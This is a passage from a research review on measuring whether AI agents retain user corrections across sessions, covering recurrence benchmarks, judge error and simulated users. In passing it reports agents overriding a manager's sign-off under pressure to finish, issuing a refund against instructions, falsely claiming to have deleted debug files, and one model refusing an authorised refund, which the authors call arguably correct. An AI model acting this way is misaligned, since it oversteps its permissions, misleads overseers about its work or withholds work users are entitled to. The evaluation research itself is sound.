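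Excluding tasks on which the rule never applied is difficult, because remembering a correction can change whether the rule applies. For example, an agent that remembers a user's complaint about scratch files might trace a bug without creating any. If the experimenter counts only the runs in which scratch files appeared, the score omits that success. It is safer to choose tasks on which agents without the correction nearly always create scratch files, and then count every run.

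Mishra and Mishra included sessions that needed no memory, as a check on whether agents could do the work. Agents without memory completed 83% to 100% of these, so the tools and instructions can't explain why they failed every session that did need memory. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) recommends reporting the difference in performance between an agent with a memory system and the same model with all the evidence in its context. Task success is still a poor measure of whether an agent followed a rule. Opus 4.6 followed the skills it had opened 76% of the time, but it passed only 18% of the tasks on which it had opened one.

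Rules often conflict with the current request, and the agent may be right to set the rule aside. If a user who has always wanted short answers asks for detail "this time", a detailed answer is correct, but a scorer that checked only the stored preference would record a violation. Under TellOnce's instructions to agents, the current request takes precedence. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts rejecting a memory as an appropriate use of it when more reliable evidence contradicts it.

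Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in one of Mishra and Mishra's extra tests. With the full transcripts in its context, it completed only 75% of the refund tasks, while the three models in the main experiment completed all of them. In the failed sessions it quoted the revised refund amount, then declined to pay it because it could find no approval beyond its own earlier messages repeating what the user had said. Judged by score alone, this would look like forgetting, so Mishra and Mishra compare each model's memory results with its own results on full transcripts. They consider the caution arguably correct for an agent in real use. The finding comes from a single set of 50 sessions.

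Pressure to finish a task can also lead agents to break rules. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) puts a rule in an internal work document and gives the agent a request it can complete only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's sign-off. The software tells the agent to continue whenever it stops early. Across 12 open models, almost all violations came after the agent had read the rule, and in most of the runs that a judge reviewed, the agent had written the rule down first. Agents also broke a rule more often when it was in a document than when the user stated it. They might likewise follow a correction in a memory file less reliably than one in the user's own message, although the benchmark didn't test memory files.

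An agent can pass a memory test without remembering anything, because of the test's wording or what earlier sessions leave behind. Feng and colleagues gave each question and its task in separate sessions, so that neither could prompt the other. They also asked the models the questions without any history, and every model answered fewer than 3% correctly. Mishra and Mishra searched each test session's material for the needed value, but in early runs some agents still succeeded without using memory. Those agents had issued the refund in the first session, against instructions, and the record still showed it as paid at test time. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the refund happens during the test session. In a debug-files test, a clean-up script left over from the learning phase could cause the same problem.

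Judge errors do less harm when they are equally common in every condition. Suppose a judge wrongly fails a share *f* of the compliant outputs and wrongly passes a share *g* of the violations. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the measured rate is

measured = *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*) × *p*

Every difference between two conditions then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − *f* − *g*, which cancels out of the normalised score. The judge that TellOnce uses during work made three mistakes when Zhou and colleagues tested it on 48 outputs. Those error rates give *f* + *g* = 0.125, so a true gap of 40 points would be measured as 35, and the normalised score would not change.

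A judge whose errors differ between conditions biases the comparison. An agent that has the rule in its context may write "I have removed all debug files" when it hasn't, and a judge that reads only the reply would mark the agent as compliant. An agent that never had the rule would not make that claim. Inspecting the workspace prevents this, but hiding the condition from the judge doesn't.

### Rules that are easy to check

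The score also depends on which rules the test contains. Nepal, Soh and colleagues examined this in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027), an audit of a GPT-4o agent that guided people in reflecting on their careers in a randomised trial. The agent's rules were in its system prompt throughout, so the audit did not test memory. The trial ran twice with different prompts. The researchers used language models to label all 17,930 messages, after checking the models' labels against those of two people.

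| Behaviour | Instruction in study 1 | Result | Instruction in study 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies within two sentences | Be concise | 24% | One or two sentences | 72% |
| Scripted ending | Required | 97% of sessions | Required | 98% of sessions |
| Replies with praise | Don't overdo it | 84% | Don't validate automatically | 52% |
| Replies that challenge the user | None | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |
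| Replies with several questions | Ask one at a time | 39% | None | 42% |

The agent mostly followed the length limit and nearly always gave the scripted ending. Praise fell under the firmer wording but still appeared in half of the replies. The request for gentle challenges had no visible effect compared with the first study, which made no such request. The participants also differed between the studies, so the prompt may not explain every change. The two people who tested the labels agreed poorly on what counts as a challenge (kappa 0.34), but challenges were so rare that this hardly affects the result.

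Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that could be checked from its output. It didn't follow all such rules, though. The rule to ask one question at a time made almost no difference, even though questions are easy to count. The first prompt also required at least 15 user responses per session, and only 7% of sessions reached that number.

The same agent with the same instructions can have very different average compliance depending on which rules a test includes and how it scores them. Testing only the second study's length limit and scripted ending would give an average of 85%. Adding the rules on praise and challenge, scored by reply, would lower it to about 55%. But the prompt never asked for a challenge in every reply, and 45% of participants received at least one over the whole programme. Scoring the challenge rule by participant would raise the average to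 about 66%.

Many real corrections are hard to check. Zhou and colleagues gave TellOnce 31 clearly specified rules, 19 of which could not be judged reliably from what the software observes while an agent works. TellOnce correctly built no checks for those 19. It built checks for 11 of the other 12, and eight of those passed all their validation cases. A benchmark limited to rules that software can check while the agent works would leave out more than half of this set.

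Models also follow some program-checkable rules more reliably than others. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested models on formatting rules with and without a maths problem to solve in the same reply. With the problem added, compliance with a rule to end on a set phrase fell by 50 points for a DeepSeek model and by 17 for each of the other two. Compliance with rules against using commas or certain words stayed at or near 100%. In Gamage's long conversations, compliance with prohibitions declined while compliance with some requirements held steady, so neither kind of rule is safer in general. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, the vulnerable rules call for an action at the very end, as "Clean them before stopping" does.

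## Tests of whether a fixed error comes back

Recurrence is the return of an error that someone has already fixed, and it is the plainest sign that a correction has failed. To measure it, researchers start from an error, make sure a fix follows, and then give the agent a chance to repeat the error. These studies rarely include a user who complains. Usually a set of tests or a scoring program detects the failure and the agent repairs its own work, though in one experiment the test software made the repair.

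### Recurrence and its control

*PRECEPT* defines recurrence with two probabilities and their difference:

recurrence rate = probability of the error on a later task, given that the agent has fixed the same kind of error before

baseline rate = probability of the error on that task with no earlier error or fix

retention gain = baseline rate − recurrence rate

The gain is zero when the correction has no effect on later work, and it equals the baseline rate when the error never returns. Suppose an agent leaves debug files behind on 70% of bug fixes when nobody has complained, and on 40% after a complaint. The gain is 30 points, even though a 40% recurrence rate sounds bad by itself.

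A recurrence study has to begin with an error, so almost any fix looks effective without a baseline from agents that never met the earlier task. Every sequence of tasks in *PRECEPT* starts with code that has a security flaw, so the initial error rate is 100% by construction. After repairing that code, agents wrote the same class of flaw in 26.7% of later runs. Agents that had never met the earlier task produced the flaw on the same later tasks 27.5% of the time, so the gain was 0.8 points, although the drop from 100% alone would suggest that the repair prevented nearly three quarters of the errors. The researchers had chosen starting tasks that the agents failed most often, so the next task was bound to look better, as it does after a complaint in a session log.

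### The same kind of flaw in a later task

*PRECEPT* tests three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, on each of 14 sequences of Python tasks built for the study.

1. The agent writes code that works but is insecure. It might, for example, store whatever callers send without any limit, which lets an attacker exhaust the machine's resources.
2. The test harness, the software that runs the experiment, shows the agent the failing security tests. The message lists the inputs, the expected results and what the code did, but doesn't name the flaw or suggest a fix.
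3. The agent repairs its own code. The sequence continues only if the new version passes both the security tests and the tests of ordinary function.
4. The agent does zero, three or six tasks that target other kinds of flaw.
5. The agent gets two tasks that invite the original kind of flaw. One is a variant of the problem it repaired, and the other is a different problem.

The agents repaired the code in 36 of 42 cases (85.7%), so they could usually write a secure version when they saw the failing tests. The researchers then ran the later tasks five times each under several conditions. In one, the agent started a new session with only what it had saved in its instruction files or built-in memory. In another, it continued in the same session, with the whole conversation about the repair still in its context. In a third, the harness asked the agent after the repair to write what it had learned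 in the instruction file it reads at the start of every task, and the later task ran in a new session.

The table shows how often the flaw appeared, in percent, by the number of tasks in between.

| Condition | Variant, 0 between | Variant, 3 | Variant, 6 | Different problem, 0 between | Different problem, 3 | Different problem, 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier fix (baseline) | 36.7 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
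| New session | 35.6 | 35.8 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| Same session | 13.9 | 17.1 | 15.4 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 25.1 |
| New session with the agent's note | 13.9 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 15.6 | 16.7 |

The headline figure of 26.7% is the average of the six results in the "new session" row. These results are close to the baseline because none of the 36 later sessions contained a trace of the repair. The researchers had switched on the agents' memory features, but no agent recorded the repair by itself. Because the agents had not stored the lesson, the later task did not test whether they would apply it.

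If nothing carries over, the number of tasks in between can't matter much either. One gain in that row, 6.1 points on variants after six tasks, has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Chance is the most likely explanation, because a real effect should not be larger after six tasks than immediately after the repair.

In the same session, the repair reduced how often the flaw appeared in variants of the repaired problem, from 36.7% at baseline to 13.9% straight afterwards and 15.4% after six other tasks. Six tasks is a short delay, though, perhaps 50 tool calls, since an agent typically made about nine calls per task in other runs on the same set of problems.

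Keeping the repair in view didn't help on a different problem with the same kind of flaw. The agents had apparently learned how to fix the original problem but not what was wrong with it in general. When asked to write a note about the lesson, they did so in 28 of 36 cases, but 13 of those 28 notes tied the lesson to functions or fields of the task they had just repaired. The notes lowered recurrence by about 22 points on variants, but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points on different problems, a gain that could not be distinguished from zero.

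In an earlier experiment with 135 repairs, the same researchers tried a different kind of memory, pasting the failed code and its repair word for word into the next session's prompt. On variants of the repaired problem, Qwen Code wrote working, secure code in 25.7% of runs with no earlier repair, 29.1% in a new session after a repair, 62.3% in a new session with the pasted record, and 79.4% in the same session as the repair. The record therefore gave Qwen Code about two thirds of the improvement seen in the same session, Codex half, and Claude Code a third. On different problems, the record raised the rate by 9 to 10 percentage points for two of the agents, but lowered Qwen Code's from 60.0% with no earlier repair to 50.9%.

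### How far the 26.7% reaches

All three agents ran on the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the Claude Code figures are not evidence about Anthropic's models. Codex did slightly better after a repair than at baseline (24.8% against 30.0%) and Qwen Code slightly worse (29.2% against 25.4%). These differences look like noise, but the hundreds of runs come from only 14 sequences, so the test could miss a real gain of a few percentage points.

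The way the study counts errors can also make a fix look better than it is. A run counts as a recurrence only if the code passes its ordinary tests and fails the security tests, so broken code counts as no recurrence. On the benchmark's held-out tasks, the same agents wrote working code only about half the time. If a repair taught an agent to reject valid input, the recurrence rate would fall even though the agent had become less useful. The earlier experiment avoids this by counting only code that both works and is secure as a success.

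The agents also received much less information than a user's correction can give. A failing test shows that something is wrong with one piece of code. It contains nothing like the "again" in the debug-files complaint, so an agent could reasonably assume that the repair was all that was needed. A developer who had written "you never limit what callers can store, always set a maximum" would have stated both the general rule and how long it applies. *PRECEPT* measures whether agents work out a lasting rule from a single repair, and these agents almost never do unless someone asks for a note.

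A test needs one more condition to separate the effect of making the repair from the effect of hearing the complaint. In the debug-file example, one group of agents would clean up after a complaint, a second would clean up only because an automatic check failed, and a third would start fresh. If the first two groups did equally well on the next bug, the complaint itself would have added nothing. The TellOnce evaluation counted how often agents violated preferences that a simulated user had already expressed, which is a form of recurrence, but it had no group that made the repair without the feedback.

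### Fixes that the agent later undoes

An error can also return within the same job, when a later action reverses the fix. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 129 errors from the task attempts of ten open-weight models and saved the history and the state of the environment just after each one. The software typically reports success despite the error, as when an agent serving a phone company's customer switches on roaming for the wrong line. Other models then took over from the saved points, so most inherited an error they had not made.

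The harness gave each model one of four levels of help: none, a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, the location of the mistake, or a repair plan. The plan described what the action had changed, gave a verified way to undo it if one existed, and advised when to involve the user. The model still had to carry out the repair. A program checked after each observable step whether the error was still there, which showed when a model corrected it and whether the correction lasted.

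Even with a repair plan, the 12 models ended with the error corrected in only 11% of runs. The table shows what happened to the corrections made in runs with a plan, across the three environments.

| Environment | Runs that corrected the error | Runs that later undid the correction | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BFCL (scripted requests for work with software tools) | 84 | 13 | 15% |
| τ²-bench (customer service with a simulated user) | 58 | 4 | 7% |
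| AppWorld (personal apps) | 26 | 1 | 4% |

In BFCL, the fixed error came back in 13 runs. It was still there at the end of 12 of them, and in the other the model corrected it again. Ten of the 13 runs were by open-weight models, and in all ten the reversal followed actions the user had not requested. The differences between the environments are uncertain because the rough 95% intervals for the reversal rate overlap, at 9% to 25% in BFCL and 1% to 19% in AppWorld.

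In a control experiment, the harness carried out the corrective steps for 18 of the BFCL errors and wrote them into the history, and ten open-weight models continued from there. The model undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs (11%), and in 17 of those it was still undone at the end. These models had not made the repair themselves, but they could see it in their context. They reversed it about as often as models that had followed a plan, although the two groups of runs cover different sets of errors.

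Corrections lasted better when models made them without a repair plan. Dokme and colleagues ran each error that had a known fix three times per model and condition. In BFCL, models with a plan undid 37 of 288 corrections (13%). Without a plan, they made far fewer corrections, at least 109, but undid none. Four models made most of those 109 corrections. Two of the four, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, each undid six corrections when they had a plan, so differences between models can't fully explain the result. Perhaps a model that identifies an error by itself better understands why the result was wrong, or perhaps the errors that models find without a plan are also the ones that later work seldom affects.

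These shares have no baseline. Telling whether a correction offers any protection requires knowing how often a model that starts from a clean state makes the same erroneous change during the rest of the job. If that happened in 15% of runs, the 13 reversals in BFCL would be no more than the ordinary error rate. The delay was also short, because on the errors with a known fix in BFCL and τ²-bench, runs with a plan typically lasted 7 to 12 model calls. A model that reverses a repair within a dozen calls, with the repair still in its context, has failed to act on available information rather than forgotten it.

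### Meeting the same task three times

In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent that succeeds after a mistake has learned from it or just got lucky on the retry. They gave an agent the same task in three separate encounters and counted how many of its first successes it could repeat.

Corrections usually reach later sessions only as text, but Self-Direction stores them as trained parameters. After a failed attempt, the agent reviews what it did, writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour, and trains a small adapter on them, leaving the original model unchanged. It does this without help from a user or a stronger model. The system stores each adapter, which takes about 85 MB for the 27-billion-parameter model in the main experiments, and loads it when a later task resembles the one that produced it. According to the paper,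 a user's report could start the process, but the experiments use verified failures on benchmark tasks.

The measure starts from 185 mistakes, which are tasks from three benchmarks that the agent had failed before. The quantity pass^k is the share of these tasks that the agent solves at every encounter from the first to the *k*th. The share of corrections preserved is then

corrections preserved at encounter *k* = pass^k / pass^1

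so the denominator contains only the tasks that the agent solved the first time it met them again. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Solved at encounter 1 | Solved at 1 and 2 | Solved at 1, 2 and 3 | Preserved at encounter 2 | Preserved at encounter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent | 42 | 22 | 18 | 22/42 = 52.4% | 18/42 = 42.9% |
| With Self-Direction | 52 | 40 | 35 | 40/52 = 76.9% | 35/52 = 67.3% |

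The base agent keeps nothing between encounters, so its 42.9% is the baseline for this ratio without retention. If every task had the same 22.7% chance of success (42 of 185), only about 23% of the first successes would recur at the second encounter, and about 5% would recur at both the second and third. The real figures are much higher because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that failed an easy task through bad luck will probably solve it the next three times. Someone who saw only that the agent had repeated 18 of its 42 successes might think it had learned something.

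Compared with that baseline, Self-Direction preserved about 24 percentage points more of its first successes at the third encounter. The counts are easier to compare than the percentages, because Self-Direction solved 52 tasks at the first encounter and the base agent solved 42. Self-Direction solved 35 of the 185 tasks at all three encounters, and the base agent solved 18. Thirteen of the 17 extra tasks came from GAIA, a set of research questions that need web searches and tools. On Terminal-Bench, which has tasks for a command-line agent, the two versions did about equally well, preserving 7 of 13 and 6 of 12 first successes. Even with Self-Direction, the agent failed 133 of the 185 tasks at the first encounter, so most of the original mistakes remained unsolved.

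Kansal and colleagues call a solved task a "mistake avoided", which may overstate what happened. Both versions had up to two full attempts at each encounter. In the system as the paper describes it, the unchanged model always tries a task first, and a stored lesson is used only after that attempt fails. If the repeated encounters worked the same way, an agent could have made the old mistake each time and then recovered with the adapter's help. A user who had complained about the mistake itself would then see it again, even though the final result was good.

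The task was also identical at each encounter, so this is the easiest form of the test. The result is closer to the "variant" columns in *PRECEPT* than to the "different problem" columns. The paper's separate evidence on new tasks consists of success rates, which do not show whether any particular error came back. For example, adapters that the agent had trained on failures in easier GAIA questions raised its success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%.

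### Old requirements under a hundred changes

Software developers use the word "regression" for an error that returns or a working feature that a later change breaks. They look for regressions by rerunning old tests after every change. A benchmark can test an agent the same way over a long series of requests. But each agent writes its own version of the program, and as small differences accumulate, tests written for the original developers' code soon stop fitting the agent's.

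*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests only a program's external behavior. The agent builds a small web server that stores records such as users and orders, then receives 100 change requests. Each request bundles five changes, such as adding a field, renaming one or linking two kinds of record. After every turn, a program generates new tests from the current specification and runs them by sending requests to the server. The tests include earlier changes that are still part of the specification, so an agent fails if it breaks an old feature while adding a new one. A scenario ends at the first turn the agent can't get right, and the score is the number of turns passed, including the initial build.

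The researchers tested seven open-weight models in six agent programs on 20 scenarios. Without feedback from the tests, the best combination, the model GLM-5 in the program Mini-SWE, passed only 6.2 turns on average. The same model passed 4.5 turns in OpenCode and 1.8 in OpenHands, and several models averaged less than one. When agents could see which tests had failed and had two more attempts per turn, they passed up to 12 times as many turns. Every model did better with detailed error messages than with none, and most of the gain from extra attempts came from the first three to five.

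Counting turns before the first failure exaggerates differences in reliability. If an agent had the same chance *p* of passing each turn, it would pass an average of *p* / (1 − *p*) turns before its first failure in an unlimited series. An average of 6.2 then corresponds to a chance of about 86% per turn. To average 50 of the 101 turns, an agent would need a little over 98%, so a gain of around 12 points per turn raises the score eightfold. In practice the chance probably isn't constant, since the program grows to as many as 6,000 lines.

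The benchmark reruns old tests, but its headline scores do not measure recurrence either. Without feedback, a scenario stops at the first failure, so a fixed error cannot come back. With feedback, the harness reports the failing tests, and the scenario continues after the agent repairs the code. If the same feature breaks again 30 turns later and the agent repairs it within its allowed attempts, the turn still counts as passed. The score also combines old features that broke with new ones that the agent never got right. The agent's context may also be compacted during a long scenario, and the summary could omit a requirement, as happened with the ProgramBench rules.

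The researchers could calculate a recurrence rate from the same runs if they logged each test separately and counted those that failed, passed after a repair and failed again later. A reasonable baseline would be how often the test for the same requirement fails later in another run where the agent got it right the first time. The failure rate of other tests that passed from the start would be too low a baseline, because a requirement the agent once got wrong is probably harder than average, and its test would fail more often afterwards even if the repair had taught the agent something. Sobal and colleagues give every model the same 20 scenarios and have repeated some configurations five times, so their data should contain such pairs of runs, at least for changes that come early enough for both runs to reach them.

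## Simulated users who issue the corrections

In recurrence studies, a program usually finds the mistake. Many complaints about agents are too vague for a program to check, so testing user corrections requires a user who reads a great many answers. When Zhou, Guo and colleagues evaluated TellOnce, the learning phase alone produced about 16,000 answers across all the memory systems, models and user profiles. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 270 hours and would probably judge the later ones less carefully.

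A simulated user can review many answers and apply the same preferences to all of them. It can also start afresh with each agent. But it may not complain about the same things as a person, at the same moments or in similar words.

### Scripts, hidden profiles and real records

The simplest simulated user is a script that sends prepared messages at fixed points, as in the inbox experiment. These messages may not fit what the agent has done, such as a complaint about debug files when the agent left none.

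Some simulators, such as the one in TellOnce, are language models that have a hidden profile of preferences and complain when an answer violates one of them. For others, researchers extract what a real user wanted in a recorded session, or how that person writes, and give this to the model that plays the user.

Simulators also differ in what they can see and do. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) built one that can chat, click through a web interface and call software functions. They tried it on a shopping agent and on a support agent for an education website. These abilities matter for corrections because a simulator that reads only the agent's message "The bug is fixed" can't notice leftover debug files, which a real user would find by opening the folder.

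*VISTA* includes six measures of a simulator's quality. The realism measure uses a judge model to check whether each message fits the simulator's own profile, goal and background knowledge, so a simulator could score well by consistently playing an implausible customer. Another measure counts the distinct failures that the conversations bring out in the agent. Finding more failures is useful for testing a product, but in a retention test it could mean that the simulated user teaches the agent more than a real one would.

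### How the TellOnce simulator decides to object

In the TellOnce learning phase, the simulator works in four steps. It interprets the exchange so far, identifies which preferences in its profile apply, decides whether to object, and checks for violations it has overlooked. If it objects, it writes a complaint in ordinary language about what the agent did. It doesn't review the agent's revised answer.

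To validate the procedure, Zhou, Guo and colleagues used the histories of five AI researchers, separate from the three profiles in the main evaluation. They picked 357 moments when a researcher had corrected an agent and 433 matched moments when the researcher had not. The simulator had to decide whether to object at each moment.

| Measure | Score | What it measures | What an error does in a retention test |
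| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 0.864 | Of the simulator's objections, the share where the researcher also objected | The agent gets teaching that a real user would not have given |
| Recall | 0.953 | Of the researchers' corrections, the share where the simulator also objected | The agent may never hear of a rule on which it is later tested |
| Specificity | 0.940 | Of the moments when the researcher didn't object, the share when the simulator didn't either | The same as for precision |
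| Preference recovered | 0.668 | Of the researchers' corrections, the share where the simulator's complaint expressed the same preference | The agent learns a different lesson from the one the person meant |

Precision depends on how often people object, and the sample contains nearly as many corrections as silences. If a user objected to only 100 answers in 1,000, a simulator with the same recall and specificity would match 95 of those objections and add 54 of its own, so its precision would fall to 0.64.

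The last figure is the weakest. The simulator nearly always detected that something was wrong, but in a third of the cases it didn't express the preference behind the researcher's complaint. For instance, it might object to a long summary when the researcher was annoyed about debug files.

This error can't occur in the same form in the main evaluation, because the profile defines what the user wants and there is no real person whose meaning the simulator could miss. The 0.668 is therefore more relevant to how well the results would carry over to real users than to the scores themselves. A related problem does affect the scores. An agent can lose points for violating preferences that the simulator never mentioned during learning, because the judge counts violations of every applicable preference in the profile.

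The validation also tests one decision at a time, in a conversation that a real person had steered up to that point, whereas in the learning phase the simulator's own complaints shape what comes next. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) measured how closely several other simulators matched the real user over consecutive replies, with a judge model rating similarity from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 53.2 on single replies and 44.9 when it had to write three in a row, and all the others declined too.

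### People and models as customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers in the benchmark τ-bench with people. In τ-bench, an agent handles airline bookings or shop orders for a customer with written instructions, and a program checks the resulting database.

The participants were 451 adults in the United States, aged 18 to 80, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. Of these, 89% gave English as their main language. Each participant read a customer's situation, such as needing a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chatted with the agent in that role and filled in a survey. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations and a measure of how much groups of people differ.

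A judge model removed conversations in which the participant had played the role badly or rushed the survey. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher would have kept. The remaining participants may therefore be slightly more diligent than real customers.

Then 31 language models played the same customers: 18 proprietary models, nine open-weight ones and four trained to imitate users or people. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers compared people and simulators on several measures in each of four dimensions of behaviour. The table gives one or two of the measures for each dimension.

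| Dimension | Measure | People | Simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Communication style | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
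| Reaction to errors | Messages that switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

For a simulator's value *M* and the human value *H*, the score on a measure is

score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

so identical values score 100. GPT-4o's politeness gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Each dimension's score is the average of its measures. The overall index averages the four dimensions with two more scores, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its rate with people and one for how closely the simulator's survey answers match theirs. Different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and more capable models were not reliably better.

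On reaction to errors, the measure most relevant to corrections, the simulators scored from 43 to 88 and people scored 93.5. The choice of simulator model could therefore change how an agent learns that it has made a mistake. In one task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human customer answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised and asked for three bags on a booking that the agent had just said was for another trip.

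This dimension is also the least certain, because the researchers count particular words and phrases in all of a user's messages without checking whether an error came just before. For example, every "instead" in a simulator's messages counts as a changed request, whatever the reason for it.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when the users were people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The rate was lower with the four specialised models than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty following the role instructions.

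Simulated users often rate the agent afterwards as well. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a scale with a range of two points. It overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of that scale's range, but rated task success slightly lower than people did. The benchmark's own scoring program also agreed poorly with people, who judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successes and 33% of those it passed to be failures or partial successes. Participants couldn't see the database, so some of these disagreements may be their mistakes. It is safest for a retention test to score the corrected behaviour directly and ignore the simulated user's satisfaction ratings.

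Asking GPT-5-mini to behave more realistically didn't fix the problem. The researchers told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

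Customer service differs from the work in most retention tests, and the participants were acting. People with real bookings at stake might push back harder. Each conversation was also separate, so participants had no reason to complain that the agent had repeated a mistake from an earlier one.

### Simulators built from recorded sessions

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned recorded coding sessions into tasks for new agents. The 11,260 original sessions came from four public collections, including SWE-chat. A rule-based filter dropped sessions with too little interaction or no usable code repository. A language model then dropped those whose main result depended on something outside the code, such as a live deployment. An agent rebuilt the rest in isolated environments, with the code as it stood at a fixed point. Only 109 sessions, about 1%, became tasks. These tasks have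 clear goals and visible results, so the benchmark covers little of the vague, open-ended work in which people may correct agents differently.

The simulator receives a description of what the original user wanted and of the situations in which that user spoke up. After each turn it also gets a summary of what the new agent has done. By default it stays silent, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to check something external. It cannot interrupt the agent in the middle of a turn.

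Four people looked at pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and judged which was real. They chose the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected by chance. But a session can look natural without containing the complaints that the real user would have made.

Kim and colleagues tested the complaints using 89 recorded sessions in which the user had objected to something, 65 of them from *SWE-Together*. They instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the user had objected to, like an agent that has lost the user's corrections, and another to avoid them, like an agent that has retained the corrections. If the simulator is faithful, the second agent should do better on a score that combines finished work with the number of messages the user had to send.

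With the *SWE-Together* simulator, the agent that avoided the mistakes won 55.6% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win, which chance could explain (p = 0.31). With the simulator that Kim and colleagues built, it won 66.3%. They found that the *SWE-Together* simulator had no suitable message when an agent left the recorded path. In 96.1% of its replays, it gave at least one passive reply, accepting the work or telling the agent to continue. Their own simulator did so in only 5.6% of its replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work that the real user never requested. A language model labelled these errors, and some of the passivity may arise because the *SWE-Together* simulator is designed to stay silent by default. Still, a researcher who relied on a passive simulator's complaints to detect a returning mistake could easily miss it.

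*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used real chatbot conversations to imitate how people write. GPT-4o read the conversations and wrote profiles of 7,275 users. Each profile contains up to 15 instructions, such as "Frequently repeat words or phrases for emphasis", usually with examples from the person's own messages. A judge model then compared simulated and real conversations on five aspects. The share of comparisons that matched rose from 24.2% without a profile to 45.3% with one. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, while the average for the other four aspects rose from 6.9% to 33.3%.

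On τ-bench, when six models played customers with randomly chosen profiles, the agent's success fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, compared with customers without profiles. It rose in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, so the average effect could be noise. Models exaggerated hand-written descriptions such as "you are an angry customer", and even added stage directions like "*sniffling*".

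These profiles describe how people phrase things but contain little about which of an agent's habits a person would object to, and a retention test needs both kinds of information.

### Which way the bias runs

These comparisons measure conversations, similarity and task success, so the effect on measured retention has to be inferred. In the table, "up" means a test would overstate how well agents retain real users' corrections.

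| Simulated users... | Evidence of the difference from people | Likely effect on measured retention | Evidence of that effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct too clearly | Measured for messages in general | Up | Partly measured |
| Never miss a violation | Inferred | Up | Inferred |
| Never contradict themselves | Inferred from fixed profiles | Up | Inferred |
| Are always polite | Measured | Unclear | Inferred |
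| Correct weaker agents more | Measured between agents; real users probably do the same | Up for the weaker agent | Inferred |
| Accept whatever the agent does | Measured for one simulator | Down | Inferred |

Clear corrections make the early steps of retention easier. "Please remove any debug files you created before finishing, in this and all future tasks" states the rule and its scope, whereas "debug files again??" leaves the agent to work out both. Real users tend to write short messages. In *AutoSim* (2026), a study of people searching for information, simulated users averaged 37.5 words per message and real users 12.8, and the two were still easy to tell apart after the prompt changed. Clear wording has helped at two steps. Constraints that stated their scope survived compaction more often in ConPACT, and TellOnce set aside corrections whose trigger was unclear. No study has compared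 how often agents follow clear and vague corrections in a later session.

A user who never misses a violation gives the agent more chances to learn. If a user objects to a violation with probability *v*, an agent that breaks a rule on *n* tasks is corrected at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *v*)^*n*. Suppose a simulator objects to 95% of violations and a person objects to 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration. After one violation, the simulator has nearly always corrected the agent, while the person usually hasn't. After five, the probability that the person has objected at least once is 83%, so the simulator's bias matters most for rules that seldom apply. The recall of 0.953 doesn't show how often real users object, because it covers only violations that the researchers chose to mention.

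Real users also change their minds. They may ask for short answers on Monday and complain on Thursday that one lacks detail. A memory system then has to decide whether the complaint replaces the earlier request or applies only to that answer. The TellOnce profiles stay fixed, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rule changes mainly in small controlled experiments. Fixed profiles seem to bias the results in the agents' favor, because changing preferences are a common reason for following the wrong rule.

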